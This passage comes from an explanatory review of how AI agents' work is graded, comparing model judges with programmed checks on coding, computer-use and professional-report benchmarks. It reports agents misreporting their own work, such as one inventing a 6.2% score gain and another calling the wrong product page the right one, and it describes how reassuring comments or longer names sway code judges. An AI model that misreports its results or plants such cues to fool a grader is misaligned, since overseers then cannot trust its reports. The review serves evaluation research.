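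The judges are models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The study also looks at developers choosing between two suggestions in the middle of other work, which is different from a maintainer reviewing a patch. Still, it shows that models have difficulty judging which suggestion another person would prefer, even when the choice involves only a few lines of code.

### Comments and names that sway a judge

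A judge's mistakes are more harmful if an agent can cause them on purpose. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested whether models judging code correctness would change their verdicts after edits that didn't affect what the code did. Longer variable names made the judges more likely to call code correct, as did comments that claimed authority or said the code was right. All the judges were susceptible in all five programming languages tested, and larger models weren't reliably harder to sway. Attempts to correct the bias didn't remove it.

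The bias can also lead judges to reject correct programs, which they did more often when a comment described a different task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from Crupi and colleagues, in which even the strongest model sometimes changed a correct verdict when someone rewrote the code without changing its behaviour.

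FrontierCode also requires a patch to pass tests, which limits the effect of a model reviewer's mistakes. A reassuring comment might raise a patch's readability grade, but it wouldn't make broken code pass the injected tests.

### A judge trained on test results

Model judges do better when they have had a lot of training in judging whether code works. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained a judge to predict whether an agent's patch would pass the tests, without running them. The judge reads the full record of the agent's work and answers yes or no. Its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The training data came from up to 100,000 coding-agent runs, labeled with their test results.

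Such a judge can choose among several attempts. Shum and colleagues had agents attempt each SWE-bench Verified task 32 times and submitted the highest-scoring attempt.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Best of 32, chosen by the better of two test-based methods | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| Best of 32, chosen by SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM chose better patches than the test-based methods, which couldn't use the benchmark's hidden tests and relied on other tests, including ones that models wrote for the purpose. This is a limited exception to the rule of preferring deterministic checks, because a model-written test is deterministic but nobody has checked that it tests the right thing.

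SWE-RM is still far from accurate enough to replace the real tests. Its AUC was 0.768 on Qwen3-Coder-Max, so it scored a random passing attempt higher than a random failing one about 77% of the time. Picking the best of 32 attempts is easier, because the judge has to find just one that passes. Shum and colleagues found that two early judges were almost equally good at picking, but one had an AUC of 0.764 and the other 0.669. An agent trained with the higher-AUC judge improved steadily, while training with the other collapsed.

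In training, the judge worked best as a supplement to the tests. An attempt that solved the task received 1 plus the judge's score, and a finished attempt that didn't solve it received only the judge's score. Since that score lies between 0 and 1, a failing attempt could never receive more than a passing one. The agent trained this way solved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% after training on tests alone. Training on the judge alone brought faster progress at first but produced a weaker agent in the end.

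The results in *SWE-RM* are compatible with those from TRACE. SWE-RM received a full record of what the agent did, including any tests it ran. When Shum and colleagues limited the judge to shorter records, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts and lost nearly all of its advantage. The judges in TRACE received two pieces of code and some context, and had to predict a person's preferences without any information about that person. SWE-RM was also trained and evaluated on test results. That makes it good at predicting them, even when the tests are unfair, but its scores reveal little about what a maintainer would think of a patch that passes.

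### Whether specific criteria make a better judge

The judges in TRACE had to decide which code was better by weighing qualities such as relevance, accuracy and style. A FrontierCode criterion can be much narrower, such as whether every line of a warning goes through `LOG_WARNING`. A model should answer the narrow question better, because the criterion supplies information that isn't in the patch about what this project's maintainer cares about. A long explanation or a confident comment is also less likely to influence the grade, because neither affects where the warning goes.

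Specific criteria help people agree. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three Google engineers judged 52 patches for five bugs, each using criteria they had written. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.31). They disagreed about the cause of the bug and about whether unnecessary changes were acceptable. They then worked out a shared template and wrote new criteria for each bug. Three other people who used these criteria reached a kappa of 0.66. The criteria mattered more than the person applying them. When one of the original engineers judged the same patches again with a colleague's criteria, kappa between the two sets of verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49.

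A model judge can apply such criteria fairly well. For each bug, Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft criteria from the bug report and the known fix, then had two engineers correct them. The same model then judged 115 patches that had already passed the test for the bug. The judge's kappa with three human raters was 0.75 on the 70% of patches where the raters had agreed from the start, and 0.57 on all the patches. People had decided that about 35% of the patches the judge accepted were invalid.

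The raters used the same criteria as the judge, so this comparison measures whether the model applies the criteria as people do, not whether the criteria are right. The paper gives the example of a C++ program that reads a value before anything has set it. The criteria require a patch to set the value directly in the definition of the data structure. A judge who followed them would have to reject a patch that set it in a constructor, even though that could fix the bug just as well. A unit test that requires a particular function name has the same fault. Engineers had to correct 44 of the 50 drafts, and they were asked to check, among other things, for criteria that fitted the known fix too closely.

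Gerek and colleagues, at the company Faros AI, tried to avoid this by not showing the model the fix. An agent explores the project as it was before the change and writes criteria that any correct solution should meet, each weighted from 1 to 3. The only information it gets about the human patch is its length, L lines, which sets the approximate number of criteria at 8 + L/12, up to 60. A 48-line patch would get about 12. A second model, which doesn't see the weights, then marks each criterion as met or not. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

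Gerek and colleagues compared these scores with test results for 7,291 patches from SWE-bench Verified. Within a task, a passing patch outscored a failing one about 83% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with SWE-RM's 77%, which came from other patches and compared attempts across different tasks. But they reached it without training a judge on thousands of labelled runs, although they used some test results to improve the instructions for writing criteria. Some bias towards the known fix remained, since passing patches that resembled it scored higher than those that didn't.

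None of this isolates the effect of the criteria. To do that, one judge would have to grade the same patches twice, once with a maintainer's criteria and once with an open question, and both sets of grades would have to be compared with the decisions of maintainers who had seen neither. Shi and colleagues designed their study to test a judge with corrected criteria, not to compare it with a judge that had none. The nearest results come from other kinds of work and are mixed. A list of common errors and harmless rewrites helped Amster and colleagues' judges of formal specifications, while Rhodes's more detailed instructions did not bring four models any closer to the reference answers.

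If specific criteria help, writing them may not take 40 hours of a maintainer's time. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for changes to software documentation, compared criteria written by models with those written by project maintainers, who took between 30 minutes and an hour per task. The models' criteria covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria. The models also wrote many criteria that the maintainers had left out, and experts who read these often agreed with them. Some of these were routine checks that a reviewer wouldn't bother to write down. However, maintainers had different editorial priorities, and recruiting several for every project proved impractical.

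## OpenComputer: checking an application's state or judging its screenshots

Some agents work in ordinary software, reading the screen, clicking and typing as a person would to edit a spreadsheet, send an email or place an order. A program can grade this work by inspecting the results, such as files, database rows and settings, or a model can judge it from screenshots and the record of the agent's actions. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 120 finished tasks. The program's verdict matched people's on 113 tasks, and the model's on 95. On websites, however, programmed rules have often rejected work that people accept.

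### Grading one spreadsheet

OpenComputer has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. In one task, the agent opens a workbook with 20 sales records and adds columns for the commission rate and amount. A formula must set the rate at 10% for monthly sales above 20,000, 8% for sales of at least 10,000, and 5% otherwise. The agent must also add a summary sheet with totals and save the workbook.

The programmed check reads the cells directly to test, for example, whether the new headers are bold, whether cell D2 contains an IF formula that gives the right rate, and whether sample rows at each of the three rates have the right values. Tasks have about seven such checks on average, and an agent succeeds only if it passes all of them. The table compares what this check and a model judge could detect.

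| Question | Programmed check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is the "8%" in a cell a formula or a typed number? | Reads the cell's contents | Can tell only if the formula or the typing appears in its evidence |
| Are all 20 rows right? | Knows only about the rows it tests | Knows only about the rows in view, and may misread small digits |
| Did the agent save the file? | Reads the saved file | Can look for a save command among the actions |
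| Is the new column wide enough to read? | Can't tell, unless somebody wrote a check for it | Can see it in a screenshot |
| Did the agent change a sales figure by mistake? | Can tell only if a check compares the old figures | May notice it among the actions or screenshots |

OpenComputer also tries to save the work itself after the agent stops, so an agent that forgot to save could still pass.

Unwanted changes are hard for both graders to detect because nobody can list them all in advance. Counting items can catch some of them. For example, one OpenComputer task is to build a recipe collection in the note-taking program Obsidian, and checking that the collection contains exactly five notes would expose any extra ones.

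Comparing the whole state with a correct copy is more thorough. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how the benchmark τ-bench does this for customer-service tasks. τ-bench computes a hash of the final database, a short code that changes if any of the data changes, and compares it with the hash of the correct final database. A single unrequested edit makes the agent fail. This suits a small database with one correct final state, but on an ordinary desktop, logs and timestamps change constantly and many final states may be acceptable.

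### How much of OpenComputer's gap came from refinement

In OpenComputer's comparison, the programmed check and the model judge used the same list of criteria. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most relevant to each criterion, then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could request more. The programmed check agreed with people on 97.3% of the individual criteria, and the judge agreed on 92.2%. The gap is wider for whole tasks because one misjudged criterion can change the verdict. The judge disagreed with people on about 8% of the criteria but on 21% of the tasks.

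Some of the judge's errors came from details that are tiny on the screen. In one task, the agent had to put "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed "alpha beta" into one. The sheet looked almost right, but the check could read the contents of each cell. In command-line tasks, an error message may also have scrolled out of view.

The checks had an advantage, though, because Wei and colleagues had already corrected them on similar tasks. They ran an agent on 450 easier tasks, about 15 for most applications, and compared each check's verdicts with a language model's. The two disagreed on at least one criterion in 159 tasks. The check was wrong in 76 of these, and an automatic repair process fixed 68 of those 76.

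The checks agreed with people on 85.2% of the 120 comparison tasks before these repairs and 94.1% afterwards. The judge agreed with people on 95 of the 120, or 79.2%. The repairs account for about nine of the 15 percentage points between the two methods. The remaining six points amount to about seven tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. Wei and colleagues describe no similar round of corrections for the judge. They also repaired checks on a random selection of the finished benchmark tasks, so some of the comparison tasks may have been used to correct the checks.

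The choice of tasks also favoured the checks, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that had a criterion no program could test reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. Their result is good evidence for programmed checks on suitable tasks, provided the checks have been debugged. As with SWE-Bench Pro V2, a model helped to find the faults and a fixed procedure then graded the work.

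### Rules that reject good work

An earlier study, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), found a different pattern on websites. It collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks and compared experts' labels for each run with the results from the benchmarks' own rules and from 12 model judges.

Experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes that the rules reported (the rules' precision), but the rules missed 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. The best judge, GPT-4o, recognised more of the successful runs than the rules did (83.1%) but had lower precision (69.8%), and no other judge was more precise. These errors had a large effect on agents' scores on the WebArena benchmark.

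| Agent | Success rate by experts | By GPT-4o as judge | By WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's success, and the rules understated it. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

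Many of the rules' mistakes were about wording. When asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, one agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The rule accepted only the park's name, so it rejected the answer. The judges were more flexible but too readily credited agents with steps they hadn't completed. One agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the cart, and the judge wrote that it had made the purchase. Another agent opened the wrong product page and described it as the right one, and the judge repeated that description.

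The experts' labels are also open to dispute. When Microsoft researchers reviewed 30 of the runs that experts had labelled successful, they considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured with a phone screenshot. If the labels were too generous, the rules missed fewer good runs than the 44% suggests, and the judges' precision was even lower than reported.

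The agents and judges in that study are now old, but the rules still reject some successes by newer agents. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four set-ups and had people review every run the rules marked as a failure. The reviewers found 9 to 14 successes among these runs in each set-up, and counting them raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

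These errors could have misled a developer. In one pair of set-ups, raising the agent's limit from 15 actions to 25 seemed to lower its score from 49 tasks to 43. After the corrections, the scores were 58 and 57, so the apparent decline came almost entirely from grading errors. The reviewers didn't recheck the runs the rules had accepted, so the corrected scores may be slightly too high.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined which kinds of rule cause this mistake. They reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that the agent had done the task in 16 of them (10.7%). Another seven tasks were impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery.

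| Benchmark | What its rules inspect | Good work among the failures reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | The agent's answer, the web address and the page | 5 of 23 |
| OSWorld | The final state of the machine and its applications | 8 of 57 |
| VisualWebArena | As for WebArena, plus images | 3 of 23 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 0 of 24 |
| AssistantBench | The agent's answer to a question about the open web | 0 of 23 |

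In Lù and colleagues' results, experts agreed with every success that WorkArena's rules reported, which suggests that stored records are the easiest thing to check. But with only 24 runs, the true error rate could be as high as 14%, the rate for OSWorld. OSWorld's rules also read the machine's state directly, yet they failed agents that had reached the goal in an unexpected way.

### A stricter judge

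A judge's verdicts depend heavily on what it is shown. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) gave judges only the task and the final screenshot. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the benchmarks' verdicts on about 90% of Mac tasks but only 71% to 79% of Windows and Linux tasks. One screenshot often can't show a background process or a changed setting. Some of the mismatches may be the benchmarks' fault, however, because the Linux tasks came from OSWorld. When Dong and colleagues gave two judges only the text record, without screenshots, one found 8 wrongly failed runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

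*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which is designed to give the judge the right evidence for each decision. A model writes a rubric from the task alone. It then rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant few. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and again with the screenshots, which can reveal claims the agent made up. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page it had read gave 2.8%.

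The table gives error rates for this judge and two older ones, WebVoyager and WebJudge, measured against human verdicts on whether the agent achieved the user's goal. The first pair of columns covers 140 runs that Microsoft's experts labelled, and the second covers 106 runs that outside annotators labelled.

| Judge | False positives, 140 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 106 runs |
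|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With a newer model, the older judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failure, which makes it useful for choosing successful runs to train on, but it rejects almost a third of successes. At the error rates in the first pair of columns, it would give an agent that succeeded on half its tasks a score of about 35%, understating success as the rules did in 2025.

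Both sets of figures probably overstate the verifier's accuracy. Its designer spent three weeks and 32 experiments improving its agreement with the labels on the same 140 runs. For the other 106 runs, the annotators settled their labels after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. The verifier had rejected 62% of the runs they labeled successful before reading these, and 35% of the runs they labeled successful afterwards. The annotators changed 34 labels, 31 of them from success to failure.

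Some of those changes were clearly right. One agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, and an annotator was inclined to trust the result until the verifier's output showed a cheaper car in the same list. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation, so the verifier's real false negative rate could be anywhere between the two figures.

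A rubric can also contain unnecessary criteria. One task was to find a concert and look up songs by the performers. Under an early version of the rubric, the agent lost points for not supplying ticket prices and web links, which nobody had asked for. Rosset and colleagues now tell the model to include only criteria that the task requires.

A rubric written in advance can't cover every unwanted action either. One agent was supposed to compare two shops' delivery times but also put the product in a shopping cart, and no criterion covered that. The verifier therefore does a separate search for side effects in each run. Judges used to be very poor at this. In one of Lù and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini flagged many runs for side effects, and experts agreed with only about 7% of its flags.

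### When the choice hardly matters

The choice of grader makes little difference on *TimeWarp*, the benchmark whose rules matched a model judge 99.87% of the time. Nearly every task ends in a short answer, such as a name, a number or a list, and both the rules and the judge only compare that answer with the same reference answer. For purchases, the agent has to report a code that the shop displays, which depends on the product and options ordered.

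The runs in the comparison were also nearly all successful, because the agent was following plans that people had corrected. The judge accepted 757 of the 768 runs, so a grader that accepted everything would have agreed with it 98.6% of the time. The rules disagreed with the judge only once, so they must have rejected at least ten of the 11 runs it rejected. But 11 failures are too few to show how the two graders would compare on an agent that often gives plausible wrong answers.

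The rules also needed careful preparation. For each goal, a language model drafted a rule along with three correct answers in different styles and three near misses. Another model then looked for answers the rule would misjudge. The finished rules ignore capitals and accents, and many of them accept a full sentence that contains the right answer, so they would avoid the mistake about Acadia National Park. Only two of the 231 goals were too subjective for a rule. The judge wrongly rejected three correct order codes because the agent listed them in a different order.

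Even with near-perfect agreement here, the graders could miss things a user cares about. An agent that ordered an unwanted product, then bought the right one and reported its code, would pass both.

### Who pays to write the check

A program can check a task when someone can specify in advance which recorded facts would make it a success. For an email, these could include the recipient, the attachment and whether the message was sent. The application doesn't record whether the tone suits an angry customer, so a person or a model has to read the email to judge that. Many requests include both kinds of requirement, and a program can check only the first kind this way.

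Even when a check is possible, somebody has to write it and keep it working. OpenComputer reduces this work by having coding agents write one inspection program for each application and reusing it across about 30 tasks. These programs can break when the software changes. In the photo program darktable, an agent correctly added a tag to three photos, but the check marked four criteria as failed because it looked for the tag in a database file that no longer stored it.

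The Universal Verifier took about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions to build, but it needs no new check for a new task. It does have to call a model for every run, and a typical run with 47 screenshots required 65 calls.

A benchmark or training programme repeats the same tasks thousands of times, so carefully testing a check is soon worth the effort. Someone who asks an agent to book one restaurant table won't write a program to inspect the booking. They can look at the confirmation themselves or leave it to a model judge, which may reject a good booking but is now much less likely to accept one that the agent never made.

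## GDPval and PaperBench: grading reports and research

Much professional work ends in a document, such as a legal memo, a sales forecast or advice to a patient. Nobody can check the quality of such a document by running it like a program or looking it up in a database. Benchmarks for this work therefore rely on experts, who usually either compare finished pieces and pick the better one or write a rubric for a grader to apply. In 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, which uses comparisons, and PaperBench, which uses rubrics, and tested whether a model could do the grading in each.

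### Comparing an AI's work with a professional's

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and published 220 of them. The task writers had 14 years of experience on average and drew on their own work. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. One task is to make a touring band's stage plot, a one-page diagram that shows each venue where to put the microphones, amplifiers and monitor speakers. Artificial Analysis reproduces this task in full in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

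In GDPval, an expert in the task's occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. The rankings show how often a model's deliverable is judged at least as good as a professional's. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

With this method, nobody has to define a good stage plot in advance. But a preference doesn't show why the grader chose one output over another. GPT-5 did better on accuracy and Claude on layout, and a single verdict combines the two. The blinding was also imperfect, since Grok's responses sometimes included its name.

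Expert comparison is expensive too. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86. Each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, and three experts graded each attempt, so at that price one model's grades would cost about $170,000. OpenAI therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5.

To test the grader, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if it favoured the model's work, 0 if it favoured the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Then

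agreement = 1 − |expert's score − grader's score|.

The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time on average, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Both figures make agreement look stronger than it is, because a grader that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%, since a tie is never more than half a point from any verdict. Easy cases also raise the average. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose the professional would agree with the experts on most of GPT-4o's attempts.

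### Grading a tree of criteria

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves. They worked with an author of each paper to write its rubric as a tree. The top of the tree is the whole replication, the branches are its parts, and each leaf is one requirement that a submission passes or fails. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total.

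Before grading, a program copies the submission to a fresh machine and runs it from the start. Some leaves concern whether the code appears to implement a method correctly, others whether a particular experiment ran, and the rest whether the results match the paper's.

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method makes a model more accurate. A small tree for it, with invented weights, might look like this:

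```
Replicate the paper
├── Training method (weight 3)
│   ├── Code implements the method (weight 2): pass
│   └── Training run finishes (weight 1): fail
└── Gain in accuracy matches the paper (weight 2): fail
```

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of whatever is directly below it:

training method = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 2/3

whole replication = (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 2/5, or 40%.

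The submission scores 40% without reproducing any result. It would have scored 60% if the training run had finished. Starace and colleagues deliberately give partial credit so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. Only 566 of the 8,316 leaves, about 7%, check a result, though how much those leaves count depends on their weights. FrontierCode treats failures much more harshly, giving zero to any patch that fails a single blocking criterion.

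A cheaper version of PaperBench grades only the rubric's code leaves and never runs the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48), so a judge's view that the code looks right doesn't reliably predict how well the whole replication went.

A person needs tens of hours to grade one submission. Starace and colleagues used the model o3-mini instead, at about $66 per submission. For each leaf, the model receives the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files. To test the model, they graded five partial replications by hand. Its grades matched theirs on 83% of leaves, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83. The larger o1 matched on 84% of leaves at more than twelve times the cost, and random marking matched on 48%.

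These error rates may not apply to other submissions. If the judge always wrongly passed 17% of the leaves that should fail, even a worthless submission would score about 17%. Yet o3-mini's own attempts at the benchmark averaged 2.6%, so wrong passes must be much rarer on poor work. One reason is that a submission with no script to run automatically fails every leaf about execution or results. Correcting for a grader's errors would therefore require separate error rates for weak and strong submissions.

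### What agreement with experts can show

OpenAI's HealthBench gives a third comparison between a model grader and experts. It contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026), and a grader marks it as met or not met. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, tested three model judges in a similar way.

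| Benchmark | Measure | Model with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Agreement, with ties as half | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| HealthBench | Agreement | 55% to 75% | 55% to 75% |
| PRBench | Cohen's kappa | 0.535 to 0.605 | 0.589 |
| PaperBench | Share of leaves right | 83% | Human grades assumed correct |

The measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In HealthBench and PRBench, the models agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with one another. That agreement alone can't establish that the models grade as well as an expert.

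GDPval's numbers show why. Suppose that in every comparison most experts would favour one piece, and that a single expert picks it with probability p. Ignoring ties, two experts agree if both pick it or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708, which gives p = 0.82.

A perfect grader, which always picked the majority's choice, would then agree with a single expert only 82% of the time. The automated grader's 65.7% agreement would mean that it picked the majority's choice in about 74% of comparisons. A single expert would pick it in 82%, so the grader would trail experts by eight points instead of the five-point gap in agreement rates.

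The same figures could also arise in a very different situation, where experts always agree on 42% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest. In that case, no grader could agree with a single expert more than 71% of the time, and the automated grader would be right on 88% of the comparisons that have a right answer. Even counting how often all three of GDPval's experts agreed wouldn't distinguish the two situations, because the expected rate is 56% in both.

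Experts sometimes disagree about work that one of them has already rejected. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, the experts preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of the new ratings. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker in most of the rest. The maintainers in METR's study were similarly inconsistent, rejecting a third of the patches that their projects had already merged.

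In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 physician judgments. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked most criteria as met, kappa was only about 0.36.

Little of the disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. About 82% of the variation remained unexplained after accounting for the physician and the criterion. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer questions might therefore help more than different experts, though missing context and ambiguity explained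 only about 3% of the variation.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

A grader can match experts on average and still miss one dangerous kind of error. If 2% of answers recommend a lethal dose and the grader misses all of them, its overall agreement with experts falls by at most two percentage points.

Rubrics can hide such errors completely, because researchers measure agreement one criterion at a time. The median HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria. If none of them concerns the dose, a physician and a model can agree perfectly on all 11 and both give the dangerous answer full marks.

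Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting errors in medical answers. A model changed only one detail in each answer, such as a dose or advice about when to seek urgent care. The same grader then scored both versions with the same rubric. On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the scores often stayed the same. In one case, the false version recommended a hundred times the correct dose.

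Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on only 69% of the answers, so how serious a planted error seems depends partly on the reviewer.

Adding a criterion for each known type of error caught more errors, but someone had to think of each type first. Checking each claim against outside sources also caught some errors that the rubrics had missed. Both methods flagged some of the original answers, and some of those flags may have been right, since a model had written the answers.

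### Splitting a rubric or adding facts to it

PaperBench is designed on the assumption that a model grades better when each question is small. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, found the opposite in a different setting. It compared five ways of instructing a model to score work that experts had already scored, including school essays, answers about biology, and records of agents trying to order DNA.

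The simplest method, giving the model the experts' whole rubric and having it return one score, worked best. Having another model break the rubric into a weighted tree of criteria consistently did worse. Dev and colleagues also report that the single rubric reduced the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale, compared with baseline graders. The baselines used the same single rubric with other models, mostly much smaller ones, so that reduction shows the benefit of a better model, not of a simpler rubric.

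The report is weak evidence against PaperBench's trees. RAND's trees rearranged a general rubric without adding information, whereas PaperBench's contain details that a paper's author helped supply. RAND also used old models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Farrow and colleagues' study supports the idea that specific rubrics help because of the facts they add. Three models graded 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct and one false answer, using rubrics that ranged from general to highly specific. With a general rubric, success depended heavily on the model. With specific rubrics, the models performed more similarly, because the rubric supplied facts that a weaker model might not know.

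Removing the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubrics reduced how reliably the correct answer scored higher on the hardest pairs, from 0.792 to 0.662, where 0.5 is chance. The share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. The specific rubrics had an advantage, since the model that wrote them had seen background information about the correct answers. Still, the same judges graded the same work with and without detailed criteria, which is close to the comparison missing from the research on code.

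### Judges that favour their own family

GDPval's automated grader was less reliable on strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this in medicine by having eight models rank the same eight anonymous answers. Judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Models from one family may share a style or criteria for a good answer, so a judge could favour answers from its own family without recognising their source.

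Rubrics barely reduced judges' preference for their own answers. With a rubric, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than others did, compared with 1.26 places without one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found on HealthBench that the size of the effect also depends on the judge.

Length is another problem, because an answer that covers more has more chances to meet a criterion. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists length-adjusted HealthBench scores. HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians' questions, deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about six points out of 100. The deduction discourages padding but also penalises answers that need the length.

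### How the graders changed in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs GDPval-AA, its own version of GDPval. Models compete with each other instead of with a professional, and a model judge picks the winner. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the first version had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. A panel of three judges replaced it on 15 June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

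The current panel has one judge each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A program picks one of them for each comparison, then converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 266-point lead means winning about 82% of comparisons.

| Model | Elo rating, late November 2026 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
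| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1600 | Fixed as the reference point |

The top three models' ratings are too close to rank them. No judge on the panel is from the same family as Muse Wonder Full or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so if the judges favour their own families, that bias hasn't kept other companies' models from the top. The ratings don't measure how often the judges agree with human experts. OpenAI's 65.7% agreement rate was for a different grader and for comparisons with a professional's work. Artificial Analysis has since dropped GDPval-AA from its main index, though it still publishes the ratings.

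Its legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, does more to catch errors that a rubric misses. Three judges mark every criterion for 120 tasks, each with 44 to 90 criteria. Separately, one model lists statements that the case documents contradict or don't support, and another tries to refute each of these findings. If a serious finding isn't refuted, the task scores zero. Harvey, the company behind the original benchmark, had found that invented content was a main reason experts rejected otherwise thorough work. The check covers only the facts of the case, so a misstatement of the law could still get through. Artificial Analysis also tested this panel for family bias and found little, unlike the medical study.

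### What a fixed check can take over

Parts of a report are still suitable for deterministic checks, even if the whole isn't.

| Part of the work | What a program can check | What is left to judge |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Whether the stage plot is a one-page PDF with the five required labels | Whether a venue's crew could set up the stage from it |
| Arithmetic | Whether the totals add up | Whether the report added the right figures |
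| Citations | Whether the source exists | Whether it supports the claim |
| Replication | Whether the code produces the published number | Whether it ran the experiment that the paper describes |

Artificial Analysis combines the two kinds of grader in a data-analysis benchmark. A model judges every answer, but a program passes any answer that equals the reference value at the requested precision, even if the model rejected it. The program can't fail an answer, so it never rejects a correct number because of how the agent wrote it. Artificial Analysis's legal benchmark is stricter about file names, and counts a memo as missing if its file name is slightly wrong.

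One of its business benchmarks could use more fixed checks for citations. The judges don't receive the source files, so they are told to check only that a citation is present, specific and well formed. An invented citation could therefore pass, but a short program could at least confirm that the cited file exists.

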